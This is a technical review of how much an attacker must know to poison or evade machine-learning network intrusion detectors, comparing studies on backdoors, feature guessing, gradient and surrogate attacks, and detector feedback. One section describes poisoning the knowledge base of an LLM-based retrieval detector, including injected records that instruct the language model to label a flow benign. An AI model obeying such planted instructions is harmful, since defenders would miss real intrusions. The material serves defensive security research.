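| Put a marker on flows and label them benign | 0.5% | Marked malicious flows classified as benign | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Choose among genuine, correctly labelled flows | 20% | Overall accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |

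The marker was an extreme value in a few features. Ten marked flows were enough to make the model treat the marker as a sign of benign traffic, and the attacker then added it to malicious flows. This kind of attack is called a backdoor. Even with 20% of the context poisoned, both models classified more than 99.8% of unmarked flows correctly, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

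The attacker who could only choose among genuine flows picked those closest to the opposite class, hoping to blur the boundary between the classes. This had no systematic effect, even on the hardest tenth of the test flows. Nassiri and colleagues caution that a different way of choosing might work better.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of controlling the labels, so it can't show that an attacker needs that control. The backdoor attacker changed both features and labels, had a different goal from the other two attackers, and could also alter the flows that the model classified later. Nassiri and colleagues cite work by Pleiter and colleagues, who built backdoors in other models for tabular data while leaving every label correct, so controlling the labels isn't always necessary, though it probably makes poisoning easier.

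Malware on the office computer also might not be able to send a flow that carries the backdoor's marker. The marker in this experiment set features to ten standard deviations above their average, and Nassiri and colleagues did not try to produce it with real packets.

### Sending traffic that may be used for retraining

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on recent traffic gives attackers some indirect write access. But they call using this access unfeasible without direct read access, because attackers can't be sure the detector learned from their traffic unless they can inspect the training set.

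The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the poisoned traffic is in the training set, it affects the model whether or not the attacker knows it is there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the organisation includes the attacker's traffic, and that the attack works in 40% of the cases where it does. The attacker then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

An attacker with read access could wait until the traffic had definitely been included in the training data, and would then succeed 40% of the time. Having fewer failed attempts matters a great deal to an intruder who wants to stay hidden, since each failure could raise an alert. Some attackers without read access would still try with a 20% chance of success.

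The Abilene experiment that Huang and colleagues describe supports this. The locally informed attacker could not read the training set but made the detector miss many more attacks. The globally informed attacker came much closer to having read access, but the attack did not depend on it.

The experiment does not show how often such an attack would work in practice, though. Its design guaranteed that the extra traffic entered the training data, which Apruzzese and colleagues doubt would happen in practice. The Abilene detector also learned from unlabelled traffic volumes, whereas with a supervised detector someone would have to mistake the attacker's traffic for benign traffic. An organisation might also retrain on only a sample of its traffic, or remove flows that had raised alerts. With a commercial detector, the vendor might never train on the customer's traffic.

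Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger case when they conclude that *reliable* access to the training data is not very realistic. Indirect poisoning is unreliable, but the need for confirmation does not rule it out. The possibility of indirect poisoning also affects their advice that organisations can avoid poisoning by denying attackers any power over the training set. Locking down the machine that stores the dataset would stop an intruder from editing it, but not from sending traffic that the organisation later collects and adds to it.

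### Labelled examples outside the training set

For most detectors, it is clear which data are the training data. It is less clear for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, because the labelled flows in the context affect every prediction but never change the model's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues define the axis as access to the dataset used to train the detector. Read literally, this definition covers the data the developers trained the model on but not the labelled flows in the context.

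The context can still reasonably be counted as training data, because its labelled examples determine where the boundary between benign and malicious traffic lies, as training data do in an ordinary detector. An attacker who corrupts those examples is in practice poisoning the detector. Unlike poisoned data in an ordinary detector, a poisoned context affects the next prediction without any retraining, and the effect should disappear once someone removes the bad rows.

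The experiment by Nassiri and colleagues can't show whether such models are easier to poison than ordinary ones. The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, the conventional collection of decision trees they also tested, but they trained XGBoost only on clean data for the backdoor tests.

Detectors that look up past cases raise a similar question. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that turns each flow into a text description and searches a knowledge base of 2,000 labelled flows for the five best matches. A language model then reads the matches and classifies the new flow. In a real organisation, such a knowledge base might take in records from outside threat-intelligence feeds or from a collection shared between security teams. An attacker who could influence one of these sources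 could write to the knowledge base without breaking into the organisation. Unlike the intruder in the office, this attacker might also be able to choose the labels.

Apurba and colleagues simulated this by copying descriptions of attack flows, labelling them benign and adding them to the knowledge base. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall:

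F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated the score separately for benign traffic and each of nine attack types, then took the average. They also tested a defence that moves suspicious records down the search ranking, such as those labelled benign that look more like attacks.

| Poisoning rate | Average F1 without the defence | Average F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
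| 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Adding one or two records changed nothing, and a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 20 records, had only a small effect. The defence did not help at the higher rates. Apurba and colleagues report that at 30% poisoning, the defended detector kept 57% of its original score, while the undefended one kept 62%.

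The detector was also weak before the poisoning. XGBoost scored 0.68 on the same flows without poisoning. In a separate test on clean data, the search found a record of the correct class among its five results for only 19% of flows. Poisoning might do more damage to a detector that relied on better search results, so these figures don't reliably show how many records an attacker would need.

They also differ sharply from the results for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, where ten bad rows out of 2,000 were enough. One likely reason is that those models receive the whole context at once, while the language model sees only five records. The goals also differed, since the backdoor attacker wanted one kind of marked traffic to pass, whereas Apurba and colleagues measured accuracy across all ten classes.

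An attacker who can write to this knowledge base can also insert instructions to the language model, which ordinary training data do not allow. The model reads the records as text, so a record can include an order to classify the flow as benign. The attack relies on this text, and the record's label and feature values hardly matter. When the model received one record with such an instruction and four clean ones, the instruction changed its answer in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases. When it received only the altered record, the rate was 35% to 55%.

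The labelled examples in the context and the knowledge base therefore belong on the training-data axis, but a single level on that axis is not enough to describe an attacker's position. An attacker might be able to write to the knowledge base but know nothing about the data behind the language model, or might have tampered with the model's original training data but have no access to the organisation's records. A useful profile would state what the attacker can read and write in each collection, and whether the attacker also controls the labels.

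## Knowledge of the feature set

An attacker who has copied the training data may still not know which features the detector uses. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an organisation that stores raw packet captures and converts them into flows only just before training. The stored file for the office computer would hold the ten packets with their sizes and times, but no packet rate or mean gap. An intruder could calculate dozens of features from those packets without learning which ones the model uses. The intruder would learn more from a dataset stored as flow records, with a named column for each feature, but not necessarily the final list of features.

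An attacker with full knowledge of the feature set knows every feature the detector uses, one with partial knowledge knows some of them, and one with no knowledge knows none. Knowing a feature helps the attacker decide what to change. For instance, an attacker who knows that the detector uses flow duration can make connections longer or shorter.

### What it means to know a feature

These levels don't specify what knowing a feature involves. An attacker might know its name, how the detector computes it, how the detector preprocesses the result, and whether the model uses it. The table applies these distinctions to the mean gap between packets in the example flow, assuming the malware sent five of the ten packets, including the first and the last.

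| What the attacker knows | What the attacker may still get wrong |
|---|---|
| The name | Which packets count. The mean gap is 2 / 9 = 0.22 seconds over all packets, but 2 / 4 = 0.5 seconds over the malware's own packets. |
| The name and computation | How much a change matters. With min-max scaling, one extra second adds 0.1 to the model's input if gaps in the training data ran from 0 to 10 seconds, but only 0.01 if they ran from 0 to 100. |
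| The name, computation and preprocessing | Whether the change matters at all. The developers may have removed the feature before training. |

In their review of evasion attacks, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker needs to know both the preprocessing and the selected features, because otherwise a change to the traffic may not change the model's input as intended. This requirement is sometimes too strict for preprocessing. Min-max scaling preserves the order of values, so a longer gap between packets always gives a larger input. An attacker who didn't know the scaling would still know that the input had increased, but not by how much.

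This axis fits A-THENA, the detector that takes packet bytes as its input, poorly. An attacker who knows this already knows most of what there is to know about the inputs. The patterns the model learns from those bytes are part of the model, so knowledge of them belongs on the next axis.

If a detector uses 30 features, "partial" knowledge covers very different attackers. One has correctly guessed duration, packet count and byte count, which is 10% of the list. Another has a leaked design document that omits one feature, and so knows 97%. The scheme also has no clear grade for an attacker who knows all 30 names but not how the detector computes the values. A profile would be more informative if it gave the share of features the attacker knows, as FAIL does, along with what the attacker knows about each.

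### Whether an attacker can guess the features

Apruzzese and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic default, because they regard complete knowledge as hard to get and complete ignorance as unlikely. They expect stealing the feature list to be about as hard as stealing the trained model. But they think an expert could guess some of the features with high probability, because all network detectors analyse either packets or records derived from packets, and their feature sets overlap a good deal.

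The first premise is sound, but it narrows the possibilities less than it might seem to. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, reviewed the features of detectors that ignore packet contents and found three widely used measurements: size, count and time. Detectors then calculate statistics such as means and variances from these measurements. An attacker can easily guess that timing matters, but not which timing statistics the detector uses. Even two measurements, packet size and the gap between packets, give 24 possible features if a detector can take the minimum, maximum, mean or standard deviation of each over outgoing packets, incoming packets or both (2 × 4 × 3).

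The second premise holds better for some detectors than for others. Two of the detectors described earlier, one with three features and one with 30, use flow duration. A-THENA, which has no hand-made features, shares none with either. elShehaby and Matrawy object that attackers who guess features from popular research datasets cannot be sure the target uses them.

This is true, but Apruzzese and colleagues claim only that an expert can guess *some* features. Suppose an attacker guesses five features, each with an independent 60% chance of being in the detector. The probability that at least one guess is right is

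1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

and the probability that all five are right is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The attacker almost certainly has some correct features and some wrong ones. Real guesses wouldn't be independent, since developers often take a whole group of features from one tool, but the guesses would usually still include both correct and wrong features.

A wrong guess about which features the detector uses can still help the attacker. Suppose the attacker lengthens the gaps between packets, but the detector doesn't use the mean gap. The change also increases the flow's duration and lowers its packet rate, and the detector may use one of those. This can work because network features depend on each other, which elShehaby and Matrawy generally count as an obstacle for attackers. They point out that such side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and an attacker who doesn't know the real features can't tell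 which will happen.

The guessing argument therefore makes a good case that most attackers know something about the features, but not that they know enough to evade a detector.

### Exact and substitute feature extractors

Han and colleagues tested this with attackers that knew nothing about the detector's model and never saw its output. One attacker had an exact copy of the detector's feature-extraction software, or extractor. They defend this assumption by arguing that researchers often publish the features their detectors use. The other attackers knew 75%, 50% or none of the features. Each of these built a substitute extractor from whatever features it knew, plus others that such detectors commonly use. All the attackers altered the timing of malicious traffic and added packets until the features calculated by their own extractors were close to values that looked benign.

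The target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector that tracks running statistics on the size, number and timing of packets. The table shows how much of the malicious traffic that Kitsune originally detected went undetected after the changes. The averages in the last row weight each kind of traffic equally.

| Malicious traffic | 0% of features known | 50% | 75% | Exact extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
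| Botnet | 83.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Fuzzing (sending random inputs to find flaws) | 82.7% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| SSDP denial of service | 53.2% | 68.8% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| Port scan | 35.6% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 97.7% |
| Password guessing | 49.5% | 52.4% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 33.1% | 41.2% | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Average | 56.2% | 72.1% | 77.9% | 83.7% |

The exact extractor raised average evasion by about 27 percentage points over the substitute built with no known features. Knowing half the features gave the attacker 16 of those points. The gap ranged from 16 points for botnet traffic to 62 for port scans. In the SSDP tests, the attacker who knew 75% of the features did about four points better than the attacker who knew them all. The search for suitable changes has random steps, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

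Han and colleagues estimate that an attacker loses less by not knowing the features. They prefer to measure how far the detector's anomaly score falls, because evasion rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. By that measure, they say, an attacker who knows no features loses at most 20%. If they mean percentage points, this holds for five of the six kinds of traffic, but for port scans the fall in the score shrank from 54.6% to 26.3%. A large fall in the score also doesn't always prevent an alert. For distributed denial of service, the score fell by 99.99% whatever the attacker knew, yet at least 44% of the traffic that Kitsune had originally caught was still detected, because the original scores were so high that even a tiny fraction of their value could exceed the threshold.

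The attacker with "0%" knowledge still knew that the detector ignored packet contents and knew what such detectors usually measure, much like the expert in the guessing argument. An average evasion rate of 56% is good evidence that informed guesses can be enough to do damage.

Missing features hurt the attackers of Kitsune less than they hurt the attackers in the digit experiment by Suciu and colleagues, who had nothing to put in place of the missing parts of their images. This is partly because the attackers of Kitsune used other measurements of the same traffic in place of the missing features, and changes that affected these substitutes often affected the real features as well.

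Kitsune may have been an unusually easy target, however. Han and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact feature extractor in tests against 12 detectors, each of which paired one of two extractors with one of six types of model. For botnet traffic, evasion rates ranged from 31% to 99%, and the highest rate was against Kitsune's combination. They varied the attacker's feature knowledge only against Kitsune, so an attacker who had to guess the features might do much worse against other detectors.

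### Secret features and features that are hard to change

Suciu and colleagues suggested that secret features might be a promising defence. In the Kitsune results, hiding every feature reduced average evasion from 84% to 56%, which gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. An operator who relied on secrecy alone would still miss more than half of the modified traffic. An organisation that runs open-source software with its default features would not get even that reduction.

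Another approach is to choose features that the attacker would struggle to change. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) rates each feature from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (changeable without breaking the connection or the attack). The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.

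One component is zero for features such as the protocol, the destination address and the port, because changing them would normally break the connection. Another takes into account how many values a feature can have. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no flag and 1 for a feature with more than 255 possible values. A third component covers correlation. If a feature has n correlated features, the component is

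0.5 + 0.5 / 2ⁿ

Correlation between features can limit an attacker who wants to raise one feature and lower another but may be unable to do both. With three correlated features, the correlation component is 0.5625. If the other four components are all 1, the total score is about 0.89, so correlation alone hardly protects a feature. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately kept this effect small because some attackers make blind changes and don't need features to move in particular directions.

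A defender can then remove the features with high scores or replace their values with a neutral constant. In tests on three public datasets, elShehaby and Matrawy found that detectors treated this way still performed well and became much harder to evade.

This defence doesn't make features harder to guess, although elShehaby and Matrawy cite it in their later review as a reason why guessing might not work. It may make guessing easier, because the scoring method is public and an attacker who knew that an organisation used it could calculate the scores and predict which features remained. The defence makes a correct guess less useful by limiting what the attacker can change.

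This also explains why elShehaby and Matrawy can say that the defence works regardless of the attacker's knowledge. If an attacker really can't change a feature, knowing about it doesn't help. Their threat model is narrower than this claim, though, because it assumes an attacker who doesn't know which features the detector uses. The scores also depend on the situation. elShehaby and Matrawy treat the server's replies as largely out of the attacker's reach, but in the office example the attacker runs the server.

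To choose which features to remove, Han and colleagues simulate their own attack, measure how closely each feature approaches the attacker's target value, and delete the 20% of features that help the attacker most. They report that this reduced evasion of Kitsune by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score by no more than 5%. Because the ranking comes from one attack, the result is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods. Still, it suggests that removing some of a detector's most exploitable features can leave it almost as accurate.

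### Attacks that claim to need no feature knowledge

Keeping a detector's features secret would achieve little if an attacker could reliably evade it without knowing any of them. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe such an attack. In its threat model, the attacker doesn't know the detector's features or the structure and parameters of its model, but can get feedback from the detector. Evasion rates ranged from 87.4% to 96.9% and averaged 92.78% across five types of attack and six types of model.

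However, the method does use feature knowledge. PLAA is a reinforcement-learning program, meaning it learns by trial and reward. It changes a malicious flow one packet at a time and receives the flow's updated statistics after each change. The paper defines these statistics as the output of the detector's own monitoring stage, and the detector's model takes the same values as input. The attacker may not have a list of feature names, but the attack program works with every value the model receives. It also receives the model's classification probabilities, which determine part of its reward.

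The experiment is therefore closer to full knowledge of the feature set than to none. Its evasion rate doesn't measure how well an attacker would do without knowing the features. To test that, You and colleagues would have to give the program statistics from a substitute extractor, as Han and colleagues did. The mismatch could be large, because the datasets in their own tests had either 76 or 41 features.

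In *Black Box Attacks on Deep Anomaly Detectors*, Kuppa, Grzonkowski and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries to the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy cite the paper as an example of work presented as black-box even though it assumes that the attacker knows the target's features or how the detector extracts or transforms them. In their view, an attack that relies on such detailed knowledge is no longer black-box.

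Whether they are right depends on whether "black box" covers the features as well as the model. Elsewhere in the review, they define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the *model's* internals, so an attacker could know every feature and still qualify. This narrower meaning works well for image recognition, where everyone knows that the inputs are pixels and only the model is secret. In a NIDS, the features may be secret too, and the narrower meaning then ignores something the attacker would have to discover. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by using "grey-box" for an attacker who has the exact feature extractor, even though that attacker knows nothing about the model and gets no feedback.

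The five axes make it unnecessary to settle what "black box" should mean. Apruzzese and colleagues report in their survey that the attack by Kuppa and colleagues changes feature values directly. The attacker must therefore know at least some of the features and cannot be classified as "none" on this axis, even if they know little or nothing about the model.

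## Knowledge of the detection model

An attacker who knows every feature may still not know how the model weighs them, so Apruzzese and colleagues grade knowledge of the trained model separately, as none, partial or full.

### The parts of a model

"Partial" is again a very broad level, because an attacker can know some parts of a model and not others.

| Part | Example | What it tells the attacker |
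|---|---|---|
| Algorithm family | A neural network, or a collection of decision trees | Which methods of attack could work |
| Architecture | Two hidden layers of 64 units each | What kind of surrogate to build |
| Learned parameters | The weight the model gives to flow duration | How each feature affects the score |
| Decision threshold | An alert above 0.6 | How far the score has to fall |
| Current version | The model trained last night | Whether the other knowledge is still correct |

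A vendor's brochure might reveal only the algorithm family. A stolen parameter file would usually reveal the architecture too, but perhaps not the threshold, which the operator may set separately. It also wouldn't show whether the organisation had retrained the model since the theft.

### Gradients, and models that lack them

With the learned parameters, an attacker can calculate which changes to make instead of guessing. Suppose a very simple model uses only the scaled duration d and the scaled packet rate r:

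score = 0.56 − 0.5d + 0.6r

If durations in the training data ran from 0 to 100 seconds and rates from 0 to 20 packets per second, the example flow has d = 0.02 and r = 0.25, and its score is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, it raises an alert. The gradient gives how fast the score changes with each input, −0.5 for duration and 0.6 for packet rate. The model therefore scores longer flows as less malicious and flows with higher packet rates as more malicious.

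The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest gradient attacks, moves every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction helps the attacker. With an amount of 0.1, the score changes by

(−0.5 × 0.1) + (0.6 × −0.1) = −0.11

and falls to 0.59, just below the threshold. An attacker who believed the threshold was 0.8 would have changed nothing and been caught. The new numbers describe a flow of 12 seconds at 3 packets per second, which would take 36 packets instead of ten, so this is a calculation about feature values and not yet about traffic.

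A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM) take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

Decision trees have no useful gradient. If a tree tests whether a flow lasted less than 3 seconds, raising the duration from 2 to 2.9 seconds does not change the output, but raising it to 3 may. Apruzzese and colleagues note that gradient attacks work better against neural networks than against trees, but they consider every type of model vulnerable. Someone with a copy of the tree could read the 3-second limit directly. An attacker could also calculate changes on a neural network and hope that they work against the trees too.

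### A surrogate in place of the real model

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested that approach using about 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several public datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. Alatawi trained fifteen detectors on 80% of the records and used one of them, a neural network, as the surrogate. Alatawi then used eight attack methods to alter malicious flows from the remaining 20% to fool the surrogate, and ran the altered flows through all fifteen detectors.

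PGD, FGSM and DeepFool (which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary) transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors. Two other methods averaged 53% and 47%, and the rest did worse.

Average recall fell from 87% to 67%, which makes the damage look smaller than it was. The second figure covers 205,224 altered flows together with 230,879 unaltered malicious flows, which the detectors caught as often as before. For the overall figure to be 67%, they must have caught only about 44% of the altered flows:

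(230,879 × 0.87 + 205,224 × 0.44) / 436,103 ≈ 0.67

The altered flows thus evaded detection about 56% of the time. Alatawi reports this figure in the body of the paper, but the abstract has 41%, which doesn't match the recall results. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for individual detectors.

| Detector | Recall on unaltered flows | Recall with altered flows included | Altered flows missed |
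|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 92% | 57% | 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 71% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 52% |
| A second neural network | 91% | 80% | 32% |
| LightGBM, another collection of trees | 98% | 87% | 25% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 36% | 72% |

The random forest did much worse than the second neural network, even though the forest has no gradient and the network was more like the surrogate. The result for linear discriminant analysis is misleading because this detector missed 57% of malicious flows before anyone altered them.

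Combining models did not reliably help either. When several of the best detectors voted, they still missed 60% of the altered flows. A group of LightGBM models trained on altered flows missed only 3%, but those training flows came from the same surrogate and the same eight methods as the test flows, so an attacker with a different surrogate might do better.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacks large language models that classify network traffic, using XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression as surrogates. The choice of surrogate made little difference. Across eight combinations of target and dataset, examples from the simple logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those from XGBoost 50.1%. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, examples from the three surrogates succeeded only 29% to 40% of the time.

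A surrogate can also be a poor substitute for the real model, as it was in Longari and colleagues' tests on intrusion detectors for cars. The attackers in Alatawi's study had an advantage because their surrogate used the same features and training data as the detectors. They also changed feature values directly. An outsider's surrogate would probably differ from the detector in several ways.

### When the surrogate and the detector differ

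*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) studies three such differences separately: dataset source, model architecture and class balance, which is the proportion of training examples in each class. The paper's framework, DUMB, is named after these three. Each can match the victim's or not, which gives eight cases.

Alecci and colleagues tested these cases on image classifiers and mention intrusion detection only as a subject for future work. Each model had to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one dataset through Bing and one through Google, set the smaller class at four levels between 20% and 50% of the training data, and trained three architectures on each resulting training set, for a total of 72 models.

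The attacks' success depended most on architecture. They worked best in the four cases where attacker and victim used the same architecture, including two where their data came from different sources, and were much less successful in the other four. When the architectures differed, crude alterations, such as a black square over part of the picture, also beat the calculated ones more often.

The effect of class balance depended on which class the attacker wanted to disguise. A victim model whose training data contained only 20% men was easy to fool into classifying a man as a woman, but very hard to fool into classifying a woman as a man. A NIDS attacker wants malicious flows to pass as benign, and malicious flows are usually the smaller class. If the same pattern holds for network traffic, a detector trained on unbalanced data would be easier to evade. Developers can avoid this by balancing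 the training data.

The evidence on data source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks on Google-trained victims using Bing-trained surrogates with attacks on Bing-trained victims using Google-trained surrogates. The surrogate and victim have different data sources in both cases, so the comparison can show that the direction matters, but not how much an attacker loses by having data from the wrong source.

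Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to detectors of faked faces. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on average when the attacker had the victim's own model and 69% when the architecture differed. When the test pictures came from a different dataset, the rates were 53% for the same model and 56% for a different one. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. However, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker has to train on different data, because all the original models, both surrogates and victims, were trained on the same dataset.

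For network traffic, *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) found that adversarial examples were hard to transfer between neural networks when both the architecture and the training data differed. Transfer was also not symmetric, so examples made on a surrogate might fool a detector even if examples made on that detector do not fool the surrogate.

These studies suggest that architecture matters less for flow records than for pictures. This may be because flow records contain only a few dozen summary values, so different models learn similar boundaries, but none of the studies tested this explanation. The attacker on the office computer can choose an architecture freely in any case, but getting data that resemble the detector's is harder. Evidence on how much this resemblance matters is limited.

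### Whether an attacker who knows the model needs to disguise traffic

Some researchers doubt that an attacker with full knowledge of the model would bother with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Apruzzese and colleagues and elShehaby and Matrawy each supply parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The trained model is on the NIDS machine, which is among the best protected on the network.
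2. Anyone who knows the whole model must therefore have broken into that machine.
3. Anyone who has broken into that machine controls the detector.
4. Anyone who controls the detector can let malicious traffic through directly.
5. An attacker who knows the whole model therefore has no need to disguise traffic.

Presumably, the machine running the detector is well protected, and an attacker who controlled the detector would not need to disguise their traffic. Switching the detector off might attract attention, but the attacker could quietly add an exception for their own traffic.

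elShehaby and Matrawy make a slightly different point about attackers who control the system well enough to submit inputs and read the outputs. Such attackers, they argue, could find changes that work by trial and error and would have no use for gradients. This may be true, but traffic altered by trial and error is still disguised traffic. The point counts against one method of evasion and leaves open whether the attacker needs to evade.

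The argument fails because an attacker can know the model without controlling the detector, or even having access to the live system. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that the source code of an in-house detector may be on a different machine. A parameter file could also leak from a backup or a development server, or leave with a former employee. Whoever had the file could calculate gradients, but couldn't change the live detector's settings and would still have to disguise malicious traffic.

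An attacker who buys a copy of the detector also gains knowledge of it without gaining control of the victim's copy, which keeps running as before. The buyer may learn less than someone who steals a parameter file because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, the code of a commercial product may not be observable. But the buyer can experiment on the purchased copy without risking an alert in the victim's network.

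The argument therefore rules out adversarial examples only for attackers who control the live detector. Attackers with a copy may still be rare, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider any knowledge of the model's internals unlikely, but this judgement about how often models leak needs its own evidence. Even if no attacker has full knowledge, tests that assume it are useful because they give an upper bound on the damage.

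### Knowledge that goes out of date

A leaked copy may not stay accurate for long, because the organisation can retrain the live model. elShehaby and Matrawy measured how retraining affects an attack based on an older version. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset divided by day, to build three detectors: a standard neural network, a convolutional neural network (which looks for patterns in neighbouring inputs) and a linear support vector machine. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample of the data from all days so far. The training data contained no adversarial examples.

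elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker full access to the model on the first day and let the attacker change feature values directly. They used the first day's gradients to generate FGSM, PGD and BIM attacks, then tested these against that day's model and the retrained models of the next two days. When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, the detectors' accuracy and F1 were at least 93% in all nine combinations of detector and attack. The table gives the results for PGD.

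| Detector | Measure | Before the attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.666 | 0.943 | 0.924 |
| | Recall | 1 | 0.501 | 0.896 | 0.861 |
| Convolutional network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.689 | 0.933 | 0.971 |
| | Recall | 1 | 0.920 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Support vector machine | F1 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| | Recall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

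Gradients two days old still helped the attacker somewhat against the standard neural network. That detector missed almost no malicious flows before the attack, 14% when the attacker used the old gradients, and about half when the attacker used current ones. A 14% miss rate might be enough for an intruder who needs only a few connections to get through.

Most of the convolutional network's losses came from false alarms rather than evasion, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, including the benign flows. On the first day, the network still caught 92% of malicious flows under PGD, but only 55% of its alerts were correct, which means it flagged about three quarters of the benign flows. It recovered mainly by raising fewer false alarms on benign traffic, which an intruder normally could not alter.

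After one retraining, the support vector machine returned to its original figures under all three attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recoveries to the way adversarial changes align closely with a model's weights, which shift during retraining. But a small shift may not be enough. Suppose retraining moved the weights in the earlier two-feature model from −0.5 and 0.6 to −0.4 and 0.7. The old changes would still lower the score by 0.11. If instead only the weight on duration changed, to +0.5, they would lower it by 0.01. A complete recovery in one day suggests that the weights changed a great deal or that the classes moved much further apart, and the result is worth checking on other data.

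elShehaby and Matrawy also don't report attacks on the retrained models with fresh gradients, so the cause of the recovery is unclear. The attacker's knowledge may have been out of date, or the retrained models may have been harder to fool in general. The experiment doesn't compare the old gradients with random changes either, so it gives little support to their suggestion that attacking a constantly changing model becomes comparable to adding random noise.

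Two retrainings over three days are enough to show that a copy of a model can lose much of its value overnight, but not that it usually will. If every day contributes equally to the training sample, new data make up half of it on the second day, a third on the third day and only a thirtieth after a month. The model might then change much less each day, and a stolen copy might stay useful for longer. If a detector retrains only monthly, the copy could stay accurate for weeks.

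## Feedback from the detector

An attacker whose copy of the model is out of date could still learn about the current one by sending traffic and finding out how the detector classifies it. Each such test is called a query. Apruzzese and colleagues grade the feedback as absent, limited or unlimited. An attacker with malware on the office computer would normally start with no feedback.

### What an answer can contain

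The table shows what the attacker might see after sending the example flow, which scored 0.7 against a threshold of 0.6, and then a changed version that scored 0.65.

| Type of feedback | What the attacker sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70, then 0.65 | That the change helped, and by how much |
| Label | "Malicious" both times | Only that both scores were above the threshold |
| Observed blocking | Neither flow reaches the attacker's server | Probably the label, unless something else stopped the flows |
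| Side channel | Replies arrive slightly later the second time | Possibly something about how hard the detector was working |

Feedback also varies in delay, reliability and quantity. A blocked connection fails within seconds, while an analyst may take days to react. An attacker who infers a label from a failed connection, instead of reading it from the detector, may get it wrong. The level "limited" covers all these shortcomings, so an attacker with ten exact scores gets the same level as one with a thousand doubtful labels. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, every paper that used the detector's feedback assumed that the attacker saw the true result of each query, and the papers differed only in how many queries they allowed.

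### Two obstacles

A NIDS, unlike an online image classifier, sends its output to the defender. Apruzzese and colleagues describe two obstacles for an attacker who wants to learn from that output.

One obstacle is that each query puts more anomalous traffic on the network, which the organisation's other defences may notice even if the NIDS doesn't. An attacker can spread the queries over days or weeks, but this gives the defenders more time to find the malware. If the organisation retrains its model in the meantime, the earlier answers may also go out of date.

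The other obstacle is that the attacker may get no feedback at all. An attacker who can't see the alerts has to wait for an analyst to review them and act, for instance by blocking the attacker's server. This may take weeks or never happen. If the analyst responds by cleaning the infected computer, the attacker gets feedback but loses access to that computer.

An attacker has to overcome both, since even someone who can see every label learns only five of them if caught after five queries.

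### Three routes to an answer

Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which an attacker could observe the results directly.

| Route | What the attacker learns | Cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Which connections got through | Finding out how the defence is set up; possible alerts from blocked queries | Whether the detector caused the failure |
| Logs or console | Labels, and possibly scores | Breaking into a system reserved for NIDS administrators | How long the access will last |
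| Purchased copy | Results of any number of private queries | Identifying and buying the product; imitating the victim's network | Whether the copy behaves like the victim's detector |

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, 2022) bases its threat model on an attacker who sends a flow into the network and treats a reply, such as an acknowledgement packet, as a sign that the detector let it pass. This works only if the defence blocks the traffic it flags, because if the NIDS merely raises alerts, the reply arrives either way. Automatic blocking is common in modern networks, but the attacker has to know that it acts on the NIDS's alerts and that it covers the kind of traffic being sent.

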